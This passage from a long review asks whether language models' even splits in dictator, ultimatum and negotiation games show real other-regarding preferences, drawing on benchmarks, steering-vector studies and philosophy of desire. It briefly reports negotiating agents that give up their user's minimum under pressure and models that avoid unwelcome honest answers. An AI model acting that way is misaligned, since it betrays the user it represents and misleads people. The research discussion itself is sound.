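Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this situation more thoroughly in *Fair Like Us?* by comparing each model's answers with those of 150 people. The model plays one of four pirates who have divided ten items of treasure. In one version, it is told what every pirate received, what each pirate's share is worth to its owner, and what the model's own share would be worth to each of them. It can then keep its share or swap with another pirate.

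When a swap would help both sides, people took it less than half the time and every model took it more than 80% of the time. People also made many swaps that helped the other pirate at their own expense, whereas most models never did. A gift in the dictator game gives the recipient exactly what the giver loses, but such a swap can give the other pirate more. For example, it might cost the model $10 and earn the other pirate $20.

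People passed up so many swaps that would have benefited them that they may not have been reading the numbers closely, so some of their generosity may have been error. The models' behaviour is harder to explain as error. Phi 4 gave away about half in Cook and colleagues' plain dictator game, but here it was significantly more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only itself. A stable concern for the other player should have affected its choices in both tasks.

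Han and colleagues studied the written reasoning of three models, and the question seems to have determined what the models considered. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal share or with what the others had. When asked about swapping, they reasoned mainly about their own payoff in 65% to 97% of cases, except when nobody envied anyone else's share. This would make sense if models had learned one norm for judging a division and another for trading.

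### When the user pays

There is little reason for a model negotiating on a user's behalf to split the difference unless the user wants it to. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites a standard summary of American agency law, under which an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the person it represents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, accordingly count it as a failure when an agent gives up its user's position under pressure. In their example, a car owner sets a minimum of $12,000, but the agent agrees to $11,500.

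In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, four models arrange meetings and buy products for a user. The basic prompt describes only the model's role and tools. A score of 1 means the user got the best deal the other side could have accepted, and 0 means the other side got everything. If the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $80 divides the gain equally and scores 0.5.

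The models' average scores were below 0.5 for meetings and at or near 0 for purchases. In the example, a purchase score that low would mean paying almost $100. Neither loyalty to the user nor a norm of equal shares explains such a price. In 95% of purchases, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed for a better deal. The other three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of their purchases but still got poor prices. Explicit instructions to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 for purchases and 0.21 for meetings, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

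Weak bargaining is a more likely cause than generosity, but Li and Shi suggest another cause. They think training on human approval teaches models to defer to whoever they are talking to, which in a negotiation is the other side. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes over the phone.

Researchers could help separate these causes by telling the agent the seller's minimum of $60. An agent that then insisted on $80 would probably be following a norm of equal shares. One that pressed for $61 would be loyal to its user, and its earlier poor results would probably reflect a lack of information or skill. If the agent still paid nearly $100, deference would become a more likely explanation.

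### What people expect of a model that divides their money

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou used Krupka and Weber's method with 2,658 people to directly measure the norm for a language model deciding on someone's behalf. In the £10 dictator game, the 1,153 British participants favoured the equal split whether the dictator made the decision or left it to a language model.

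Participants nevertheless rated eight of the eleven possible divisions as less appropriate when a model made them, including every division that favoured the dictator. Ratings fell most for gifts of £4, by 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. They fell by 0.20 even for the equal split, so some participants may have objected to leaving the decision to a model at all.

In the American experiment, 1,505 people judged how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found rejecting a low offer equally appropriate whether or not it came from a model. They found rejecting an offer of more than half more appropriate if a model had made it, by 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people find such offers unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. Participants might also have suspected that the model had made a mistake. They had no general objection to a model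 rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

If the researchers' interpretation is right, the public applies a narrower norm to models than to people. People can be as generous as they like with their own money, but a model should give the stranger about half of its user's windfall and not much more. A model that does this in a dictator game is following the public's norm, even though strict loyalty to the user would mean giving nothing unless the user wanted to share.

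The same norm may not apply to a purchase, because a user who sends an agent to haggle presumably wants a low price. A model that follows the norms for its role should therefore split a user's windfall equally but bargain hard over a price. If it offered the stranger half in both situations, it would be applying an equal-split rule where most users wouldn't want it.

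## Consistent choices and internal states as evidence

A model that splits a user's windfall equally but bargains hard over a price could be following two norms, or it could have a single, more complicated preference. Economists can check whether a set of choices could have come from one preference. In the theory of revealed preference, as Cook and colleagues summarize it, we can infer what someone values from their choices if those choices are consistent.

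Consistency here means that a person who picks one outcome over another doesn't later pick the second when she could have had the first. Longer loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are also inconsistent. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if someone's choices from a series of budgets are consistent, some utility function describes them, even if the person doesn't calculate anything.

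### Giving at different prices

In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller applied this test to generosity. They had 176 people play a series of dictator games with tokens that were worth different amounts to the two players. In one game, each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points to the dictator and 1 point to the recipient, so the dictator gave up 3 points for every point the recipient received. In another, the values were reversed, so the recipient received 3 points for every point the dictator gave up.

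Suppose a dictator divides 40 tokens in each of two games. In the first, each token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she gives it away. She gives 36, so she gets 12 points and the recipient gets 36. In the second, the values are reversed. She gives 4, so she gets 36 points and the recipient gets 12. In each game, she could have produced the outcome she chose in the other by keeping 12 tokens and giving 12, with 16 left over. If she values extra points for either player, no utility function can describe both choices.

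About 90% of the participants never contradicted themselves. Roughly 23% always kept everything, 14% always made the payoffs equal, and 6% always maximized the total points.

A test with only a few games is easy to pass. A dictator contradicts herself in the two games above only if she gives more than 30 tokens when giving is expensive and keeps more than 30 when giving is cheap. Someone who divided the tokens at random would do both about one time in 16.

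### Fixed rules that pass the test

A dictator who ignores the prices and always gives half the tokens also passes, however many games she plays. Suppose she has *m* tokens and keeps *k* of them, and that tokens are worth *h* points each to her and *p* points each to the recipient. The product of the two payoffs is

*hk* × *p*(*m* − *k*) = *hp* × *k*(*m* − *k*)

which is largest when *k* is half of *m*, whatever *h* and *p* are. Her fixed rule therefore produces the same choices as a preference for the largest possible product of payoffs. The table shows how many of 40 tokens three such rules give away, and a utility function that describes each.

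| Rule | Giving is expensive | Both values are equal | Giving is cheap | What the choices maximize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give half the tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 | The product of the payoffs |
| Equalize the payoffs | 30 | 20 | 10 | The smaller payoff |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | The dictator's own payoff |

All three rules get a perfect score for consistency. The amounts given are more informative than the score, because they distinguish a habit of giving half the tokens from a rule of equalizing payoffs. But they don't show whether someone equalizes payoffs because it is proper or because she wants the recipient to have as much as she does.

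Cook and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and others that ran tests of this kind on language models. The models were highly consistent, sometimes more so than people, in tasks covering risk, time, consumption and social preferences. This consistency rules out random answers, but a model that split every budget in half would have been just as consistent.

### Twelve models choosing investments

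A newer study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), tests consistency in more ways, but only for choices about risk. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. The choices did not affect anyone else's payoff, so the study did not test social preferences.

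The models ranked the investments consistently. When they preferred investment A to B and B to C, eleven of the twelve models also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time. Every model also favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

However, the order of the options mattered a great deal. Buchanan and Foster offered each model pairs of identical investments and scored it from 0, for always picking the same letter, to 1, for picking each letter equally often. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to picking one letter at least 95% of the time. They point out that this bias does no harm when the options are identical. In the other tests, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to keep the bias from affecting them. The near-perfect rankings therefore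 describe averaged choices, and a user who asks only once may get a less consistent answer when two options are close in value.

Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed how GPT-4o chose between those two, which it shouldn't have done. The model scored 0.301 on this test, where 1 means no effect. That corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 85%. The equivalent in a dictator game would be a model choosing an even split much more often because the list also included an option that was worse for both players.

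Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion chosen in advance, and its choices came to match those levels closely. Developers could presumably use the same method to train a model to give consistently. Its consistency would then show that the training had worked, but not whether the model had learned to care about recipients or to apply a formula.

### What the inequality estimates measure

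Cook and colleagues' estimates of inequality aversion in the plain dictator game go beyond testing for consistency by describing the utility function itself. They reverse the usual labels, using α for the dislike of being ahead and β for the dislike of being behind. They also report logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary numbers.

| Model | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
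|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The two benchmark figures for people, from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, are so close (0.42 and 0.49) that mixing up their labels would hardly affect the comparison. Some of the estimates for models are very uncertain, though. Scout's estimate is 2.6, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.1 to 6.2.

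The sizes of the estimates also depend on an assumption about noise. In the fitted model, a chooser usually picks the offer with the highest utility but sometimes picks another, and a third number sets how often. Halving both the noise and the differences in utility between offers leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For OLMo 2, this changes the estimates from 3.7 and 1.1 to 2.1 and 0.3. The dictator game data fit both pairs equally well, so within this formula they show only that OLMo 2's dislike of being ahead exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5.

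Taken literally, an estimate of 3.7 means that OLMo 2 would destroy its $10 rather than keep it while the other player had nothing. A researcher could offer the model that choice. If it kept the $10, its even splits would need a different explanation.

Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is flexible enough to "rationalize essentially any observed behavior" in this game. It would closely fit both a model that habitually answers "half" and one that follows a norm of equal shares. The good fit shows that the offers cluster in a regular way, which the formula represents as a dislike of inequality.

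They also ran a check, the pie game, in which one player divides the money and the other chooses which share to take. A selfish divider should therefore make the shares equal. All eight models tested offered close to half. Most of them also gave about half in the dictator game, so this result adds little evidence about them. Gemma 3, however, gave nothing in the dictator game and about half in the pie game, so it evidently responded to the change in the rules.

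### How control vectors work

If several motives produce the same choices, looking inside the model might help identify the motive. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In models whose inner workings are public, researchers can record activations and change them while the model runs.

A control vector, also called a steering vector, is a list of changes to make to the activations. Cook and colleagues built theirs from the currency trade, the disguised dictator game in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer a buyer:

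1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent".
2. They ran both prompts through the model and recorded the activations at each layer.
3. They used the differences between the two sets of activations, across many pairs, to find a direction from "fair" to "rational".
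4. They gave the model a new prompt and added a multiple of this direction to its activations as it answered.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the fair prompt produces (1, 4) and the rational prompt produces (3, 1), subtracting the first from the second gives the direction (2, −3). Adding half of it to activations of (5, 5) gives (6, 3.5), and subtracting half gives (4, 6.5).

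Cook and colleagues then applied the vector to the ordinary dictator game. Adding it moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, made more equal offers when the researchers subtracted a large enough multiple of it. Since the vector came from a story about currency, it can't depend entirely on the familiar wording of the dictator game. But "fair" and "rationally optimizing" are also instructions about how to behave, so adding the vector may work much like adding one of those phrases to the prompt.

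Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average gift from $15 to $55, although they built it without using an economic game. They collected altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping co-workers, and took the average difference in activations. A wish for equal payoffs should not raise the average gift above $50, half the total, but a wish for the recipient to have more could. However, applying the vector strongly in reverse also raised gifts. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. Extreme settings also made the model's answers less coherent, so some of these gifts may reflect a disrupted model.

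### Looking for generosity inside a model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of dictator giving. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 46.4% under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% when told it was a "selfish" one. The researchers analyzed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components called features. They kept 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, including in versions that said "prosocial" and "egoistic" or changed the sum of money.

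To test whether these features affected the gift, they gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing one group of features, which were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning, cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen unclassified features cut it by 0.6 points. The first group was therefore part of how the word "generous" increased the gift.

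Zhang and colleagues then made a steering vector from the features and used it under the neutral prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in other games. In the trust game, adding it raised the share that the model sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8%.

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had less success controlling the same model. Ma compared the model's activations when it gave $10 and when it gave nothing, and called the difference the "decision" direction. The model played both male and female characters, and Ma tried to change how much the character's gender affected giving. To do this, Ma took the part of the male–female difference in activations that pointed along the decision direction, and added or subtracted multiples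 of it.

Only 320 of 1,891 such interventions produced a statistically significant effect of gender. In 315 of those, female characters were more likely to give, even though many pushed away from "female". The size and sign of the push were almost unrelated to the result. One possible reason is that Ma's formula adds the same push whatever the character's gender, which could raise giving by both male and female characters without widening the gap between them. Evidently, finding a direction that tracks a decision doesn't guarantee that pushing along it will change the decision predictably.

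### Fairness, concern or a familiar word

Researchers name a direction after the examples they used to find it, but it may represent something else those examples share. The best evidence about what Zhang's vector represents comes from the ultimatum game, where adding it raised both the model's offers as a proposer and the minimum it would accept as a responder. Someone who cared more about the other player should accept lower offers, but someone who dislikes getting less than the other player or follows a norm against unfair offers might demand more.

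The words that the features make more likely support the same conclusion. They include "split" and "equal" for fairness, and "zero" and "minimal" for self-interest. This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues sorted the words with a dictionary they wrote, whose only strategy categories were fairness and self-interest. A feature related to the recipient's needs would have had no category of its own.

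The vector may only make the model name a number near the middle. To test this, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short arithmetic puzzles, and the answers barely changed. But those puzzles have correct answers, which may have kept the model's responses from changing. A better test would be a question with no single correct number and no other person involved, such as how many of 20 shelves to paint blue.

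The names of the actions can strongly affect whether a language model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that affects cooperation. Setting the activations to different points along it moved the probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5%. They also found that the model's leaning towards cooperation surged in the late layers. This surge disappeared when they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" without changing the payoffs. Three larger models that had cooperated in every round under the original labels did so in only 36% to 52% of rounds under the new ones.

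The direction doesn't seem to represent cooperativeness in general, either. In the stag hunt, where the safe choice is to hunt a hare alone, steering the model towards "cooperate" made it choose the hare more often. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably take this as evidence that the direction isn't just a code for the word "Defect", but the result also fits poorly with a wish to cooperate.

A researcher could leave the word "fair" out of the examples to avoid building a vector around it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which both prompts in a pair ask the same question and differ only in the answer already filled in at the end. For the dictator game, one prompt could end with a gift of $50 and the other with a gift of nothing. The resulting vector might still represent the number 50, so it would need testing in games where fairness,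 concern for the recipient and a habit of answering "half" lead to different choices. The table shows what should happen as a researcher adds more of the vector to a model that has $100 and initially gives little.

| Situation | Vector represents equal payoffs | Vector represents concern for the recipient | Vector represents "half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar given becomes $4 | Gift settles at $20 | Gift keeps rising | Gift settles at $50 |
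| Each dollar given becomes 25 cents | Gift settles at $80 | Gift rises less, because giving achieves less | Gift settles at $50 |
| Recipient already has $100 | Gift stays at $0 | Gift may still rise | Gift settles at $50 |
| The model is offered $10 of $100 in the ultimatum game | Rejects more often | Accepts more often | Rejects more often if it demands half |

Zhang and colleagues have already run the first two situations. Their vector raised gifts in both, but all three interpretations predict an increase for a model that starts by giving little. The point at which the gifts stop rising would distinguish the interpretations.

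The ultimatum game alone is less useful for this purpose. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses responders' decisions to study altruism in Llama 3.3 70B. But a purely selfish responder also accepts every positive offer, so more acceptances could mean either more concern for the proposer or more interest in money. Fan and colleagues warn that entirely different internal mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

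Even a vector that passed every test in the table might not affect how much the model normally gives. Adding the vector shows only that it can change a choice. To find out whether the model normally relies on it, a researcher would remove that direction from the activations under a neutral prompt. If the model then stopped splitting evenly but could still do arithmetic and explain the rules, the direction would probably be part of what normally produces the even split.

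Activations could also help distinguish a norm from a preference. Sun and Zhang built a second vector for how generous the model expects other players to be, and found that it partly differs from the vector for the model's own altruism. They used this second vector to change the model's predictions of what another player would give. A researcher could apply the same vector while the model itself is the dictator. If lowering the model's expectations of others also lowered its own gifts, that would suggest a norm in Bicchieri's sense rather than concern for the recipient.

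## When a learned disposition counts as a genuine preference

Suppose researchers found an internal direction that makes a model split money evenly with a stranger, and the model kept everything once they removed it. They would know what produces the even split, but some people would still deny that the model prefers it. These people might argue that the model learned the behaviour from text and feels nothing when the stranger gets the money. Whether those reasons rule out a preference depends partly on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers disagree about.

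### Four accounts of preference

| Account | What a preference is | When a model that gives half prefers equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of choice | A summary of what someone chooses | When a preference for equal payoffs fits all its choices |
| Dispositions | A tendency to act in ways that would bring about an outcome | When it would also equalize payoffs in other circumstances and by other means |
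| Internal states | Something inside the chooser that represents an outcome and causes choices | When a representation of the two payoffs produces the gift |
| Interpretation | What an observer has to attribute to the chooser to make the best sense of its behaviour | When "it wants equal payoffs" explains more than "it answers half" |

The first account, which philosophers call behaviourism, is still influential in economics. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss a radical version by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. On this view, it would make no sense to ask whether a model that hands over half of every budget is following a fixed rule or maximizing the product of the two payoffs.

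Dietrich and List argue that the evidence for a theory should not be confused with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots and other broken objects as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist who looks only at choices can have a theory about the mental states that cause them. Dietrich and List call this view mentalism. Motivating the chooser's actions is what makes a mental state a preference, or at least indicates that it is one.

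In an example by Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large apple is gone. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest picks medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. The guest might be following a norm of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a more complicated preference, such as not wanting to take the biggest apple. Similarly, many dictators in John List's experiment stopped giving once they could also take money from the other player.

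All three explanations fit the guest's choices, but Dietrich and List argue that there can still be a fact about which is correct. To find out which, an economist could ask the guest or see what the guest does in new situations. A guest who takes the largest apple when alone in the kitchen probably doesn't have a lasting dislike of large apples.

Their main argument for mentalism is that scientists normally accept that something exists if their best theories need it. Physicists accept electrons for this reason, and the best theories of human decisions need preferences. The argument doesn't automatically apply to language models, because a fixed rule or a remembered answer may predict a model's gifts as well as a preference would. In that case, the best theory of the model doesn't need the preference.

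### Dispositions, representations and interpretation

Many philosophers treat desires as dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper applies this definition to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

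In that case, several kinds of action served the same outcome, whereas a gift of $50 is only one action. If a model has a genuine preference for the stranger to have money, it should look for another way to provide it when the first is blocked. For example, if the prompt says the transfer will fail but a voucher will get through, the model should send the voucher.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also define preferences as stable dispositions, in their case to choose certain kinds of tasks. They had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a consistent gap between the measured preferences and the behaviour of a range of recent models, although the researchers did not test the latest frontier models. A model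 that ranks an outcome first but does nothing to bring it about doesn't desire that outcome in Stalnaker's sense.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe applied to the model's internal activity classified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers can also alter the activity that represents a square and check whether the model's next move changes accordingly.

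In the dictator game, evidence of a genuine preference would be an internal state that represents the recipient's payoff and changes the gift when researchers alter that state. Finding the representation alone would show little, because a selfish player in the ultimatum game also has to track the other player's payoff. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of dispositions to act.

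Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that, to avoid giving thermometers desires too, Dennett counts the attribution only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

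The "quasi-desires" that Chalmers attributes to chatbots avoid part of this dispute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that Chalmers takes the interpretationist definition of a desire and stipulates that it defines a quasi-desire. A chatbot therefore quasi-desires equal payoffs if we can interpret its behaviour well by attributing that desire to it, whether or not it has the desire in the full sense.

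### What makes a preference other-regarding

A model could have a preference without caring about the stranger. If it gives half because it wants the reader's approval, it wants the stranger to have $50 only as a means to that approval. Philosophers call this an instrumental desire, and they call a desire for something for its own sake an ultimate desire. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober use this distinction to define altruism. *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* quotes them as saying that egoists ultimately desire only what they think is good for themselves, while altruists have ultimate desires about what they think is good for others.

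Social scientists often use a looser definition. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites a review finding that economists and others call an action altruistic if it comes from a preference for improving other people's welfare at some sacrifice, even if that preference is instrumental. The approval-seeking model would meet that definition, but it doesn't have an other-regarding preference as defined here, because it isn't choosing for the sake of what the stranger receives.

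Some ultimate desires are neither selfish nor altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire to do one's moral duty, and Daniel Batson, a psychologist who studies altruism, calls the desire to uphold a principle such as fairness "principlism". A person with this motive may give half for the sake of fairness itself.

A dislike of unequal payoffs is harder to classify. It makes someone's choices depend on what the recipient gets, so economists count it as other-regarding. But a dictator who disliked being ahead strongly enough would burn her $10 if she couldn't share it, even though this wouldn't help the recipient. She isn't an altruist in Sober and Wilson's sense unless she also wants the recipient to do well.

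### Batson's experiments

People who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help, but they may only want to end their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. Batson reasoned that people with this motive should be just as satisfied to walk away. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was working with the experimenters, and the video was a recording. After two rounds she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching to take her place.

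The researchers told some students that if they refused they could leave, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Some students saw values and interests that closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy, and others saw very different ones.

The students who felt a lot of empathy and could easily leave matter most. They should have left if they wanted only to stop feeling bad, but taken Elaine's place if they wanted her suffering to end, because leaving would do nothing for her. They were willing to help, and Batson's group found the same pattern when they varied empathy and escape in other ways. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful", however, even students with a lot of empathy helped less if they could easily leave. They may still have cared about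 Elaine, but not enough to accept that much pain.

A 1986 experiment tested whether a desire for approval explains why people help. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had an unexpected chance to offer to spend time with her. Some answered in a sealed envelope and knew Janet would never hear about a refusal. The others knew that both she and the experimenter would see their answer. Students who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those asked to read the notes objectively, whether or not anyone would know.

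Critics have proposed other selfish explanations for helping. A student might expect to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving. But a 2009 experiment found that empathy increased helping even when people believed they could easily put the person out of their mind. A student who believes in an all-knowing God might also fear punishment for secretly refusing to help.

Batson's experiments leave a larger gap for fair offers because they compared altruism with selfish motives. A student who helps because she thinks people ought to help someone like Elaine would also stay when she could leave and help when nobody would know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule out an ultimate desire to comply with norms. So the distinction researchers would like to draw for language models is still unsettled for people.

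### "It learned fairness from text"

One argument against calling the even split a preference concerns where it came from:

1. The model learned to divide money equally from human writing and from training that rewarded answers people approved of.
2. A disposition acquired in this way belongs to the people who supplied the writing and the approval.
3. So the even split doesn't express a preference of the model's own.

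The best reply is that the second premise would also rule out many human preferences. Parents teach children to share, and praise them when they do. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz discuss people who come to want others to do well because someone rewarded them for it. In their view, such a person is an altruist if she now wants this for its own sake, however she came to want it. They call her altruism "non-classical" because a selfish learning process produced the desire.

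How a model was trained is still some evidence of what it learned. A child who shares a cake sees her brother eat the other half, but when a model gives an imaginary stranger $50 during training, nobody receives anything, and the reward depends on what the model wrote. An even split would have earned the same reward whether the model aimed to make sure the stranger had enough, to do what is proper, or to write what raters like. Training on fair answers could therefore have produced concern for recipients, but we shouldn't assume that it did.

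Models can also acquire preferences that nobody meant to train. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found many preferences that training objectives don't explain. For example, models preferred tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write freely. Fairness is unlikely to be this kind of preference, since people plainly approve of it.

### "It changes with the wording"

A second argument starts from the experiments with disguised games:

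1. Someone who prefers one division of money to another keeps that preference when only the wording changes.
2. Models often divide money differently when only the wording changes.
3. So models have no preferences about how to divide money.

People would fail this test too. In the all-or-nothing games that Capraro and colleagues collected, people were more generous when the instructions used the verb "steal" instead of "give", but we don't conclude from this that people have no preferences about money. The first premise holds for someone who cares only about payoffs, but someone who also cares about acting properly will respond to wording that changes what seems proper.

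A researcher can look for a stable preference underneath by changing the payoffs within each story. Suppose a model has $100 to divide in three stories, and the recipient starts with either nothing or $40. These gifts are invented:

| Story | Recipient starts with $0 | Recipient starts with $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz show | $50 | $30 |
| Office | $35 | $15 |
| Shop | $20 | $0 |

The gifts vary by up to $30 between stories, but in each one the model gives $20 less when the recipient starts with $40. Whatever the recipient starts with, the model ends up with the same amount as the recipient on the quiz show, $30 more in the office and $60 more in the shop. The story seems to determine how much inequality the model accepts, and the recipient's payoff matters in all three. A model that gave $50, $35 and $20 in both columns would be responding only to the story.

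This reply explains the effect of wording changes that alter which behavior is appropriate, but not of arbitrary ones. Qwen3-14B cooperated far less often when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of two actions in the prompt. No norm or concern for others explains that, and if such a small change can override a preference, knowing the preference does little to help us predict what the model will do.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers.

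Neither reply gives us much reason to think that fair offers express a stable, other-regarding preference. OLMo 2 gave away far less in the currency exchange than in the plain dictator game. If a separate agent played each game, each may have had a preference, but we couldn't use either preference to predict how the next agent will treat a stranger. If the stable goal was to please the user, the model wanted the stranger to have money only as a means of pleasing the user, so the preference wasn't other-regarding.

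### "It feels nothing"

The third argument is about feeling:

1. To care about someone is, at least in part, to feel something, such as pleasure when they do well.
2. A language model feels nothing.
3. So a language model can't care about the recipient.

Most theories of desire reject the first premise, whether or not the second is true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an exception, the hedonic theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. They object that we can imagine someone who acts from duty and gets no pleasure from it. They also argue that we could plausibly know that advanced alien visitors had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

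The example of duty shows that someone can have a desire without pleasure, but a person acting from duty wants to act rightly, which isn't the same as wanting someone else to do well. A better example is a severely depressed father who no longer enjoys anything but still gets out of bed to cook because his daughter needs to eat. If he hears that a neighbour has already fed her, he stays in bed. His actions depend on whether she eats, not on pleasure.

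If the ordinary word "caring" implies feeling, a model that feels nothing doesn't care about anyone. It could still have an other-regarding preference, since the definition doesn't require feeling.

### Five criteria

The replies are consistent with a model having an other-regarding preference but don't show that any model has one. The table lists five proposed criteria and a way to test each.

| Criterion | Test | What failure suggests |
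|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to what the recipient gets | Make the gift useless to the recipient, or offer another way to help | A habit, or attachment to the act of giving |
| Willingness to bear a cost | Make giving use up something the model otherwise conserves | A weak preference or none |
| Persistence when no norm applies | Use a situation where people rate every possible gift as equally proper | Norm compliance |
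| Stability across descriptions | Reword the game but keep the same people and payoffs | A response to wording |
| Independence from approval | Make the gift and the reader's approval pull in different directions | An instrumental desire |

A genuine preference must be sensitive to what the recipient gets, because a chooser who ignores that can't be choosing for the recipient's sake. The other criteria are matters of degree. Batson's students had limits on how much pain they would accept for Elaine, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to give no matter how much it loses. If a model has nothing to lose, its choice doesn't test the cost criterion. Stability is a fair requirement only if the same people are affected, which was not the case in the currency trade with an institutional buyer.

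Krupka and Weber's formula shows why the norm test works. If people rate every gift as equally appropriate, the term for acting properly adds the same amount to every option, so it no longer affects the choice. A norm-follower who values money then keeps everything, while someone who wants the recipient to have some may still give. Researchers might struggle to find a situation in which people have no opinion about sharing.

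The desire for approval may be the hardest influence to remove. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) never gave the models any cue about what the user wanted them to prefer. That is sensible but may not be enough, because Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models avoid choosing questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would help. In a stronger test, the user would openly prefer that the model keep the money, without telling it to. If the model still gave, and gave less when the recipient needed less, a desire for approval would be an unlikely motive.

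### Three hard cases

The criteria give different results for a program that divides every sum by two, a person who shares out of duty but doesn't care about the recipient, and a model that gives 28% because people do.

| Criterion | Program | Dutiful person | 28% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to what the recipient gets | No | Only if her duty depends on it | Only if people's gifts depend on it |
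| Bears a cost | Has nothing to lose | Yes | Untested |
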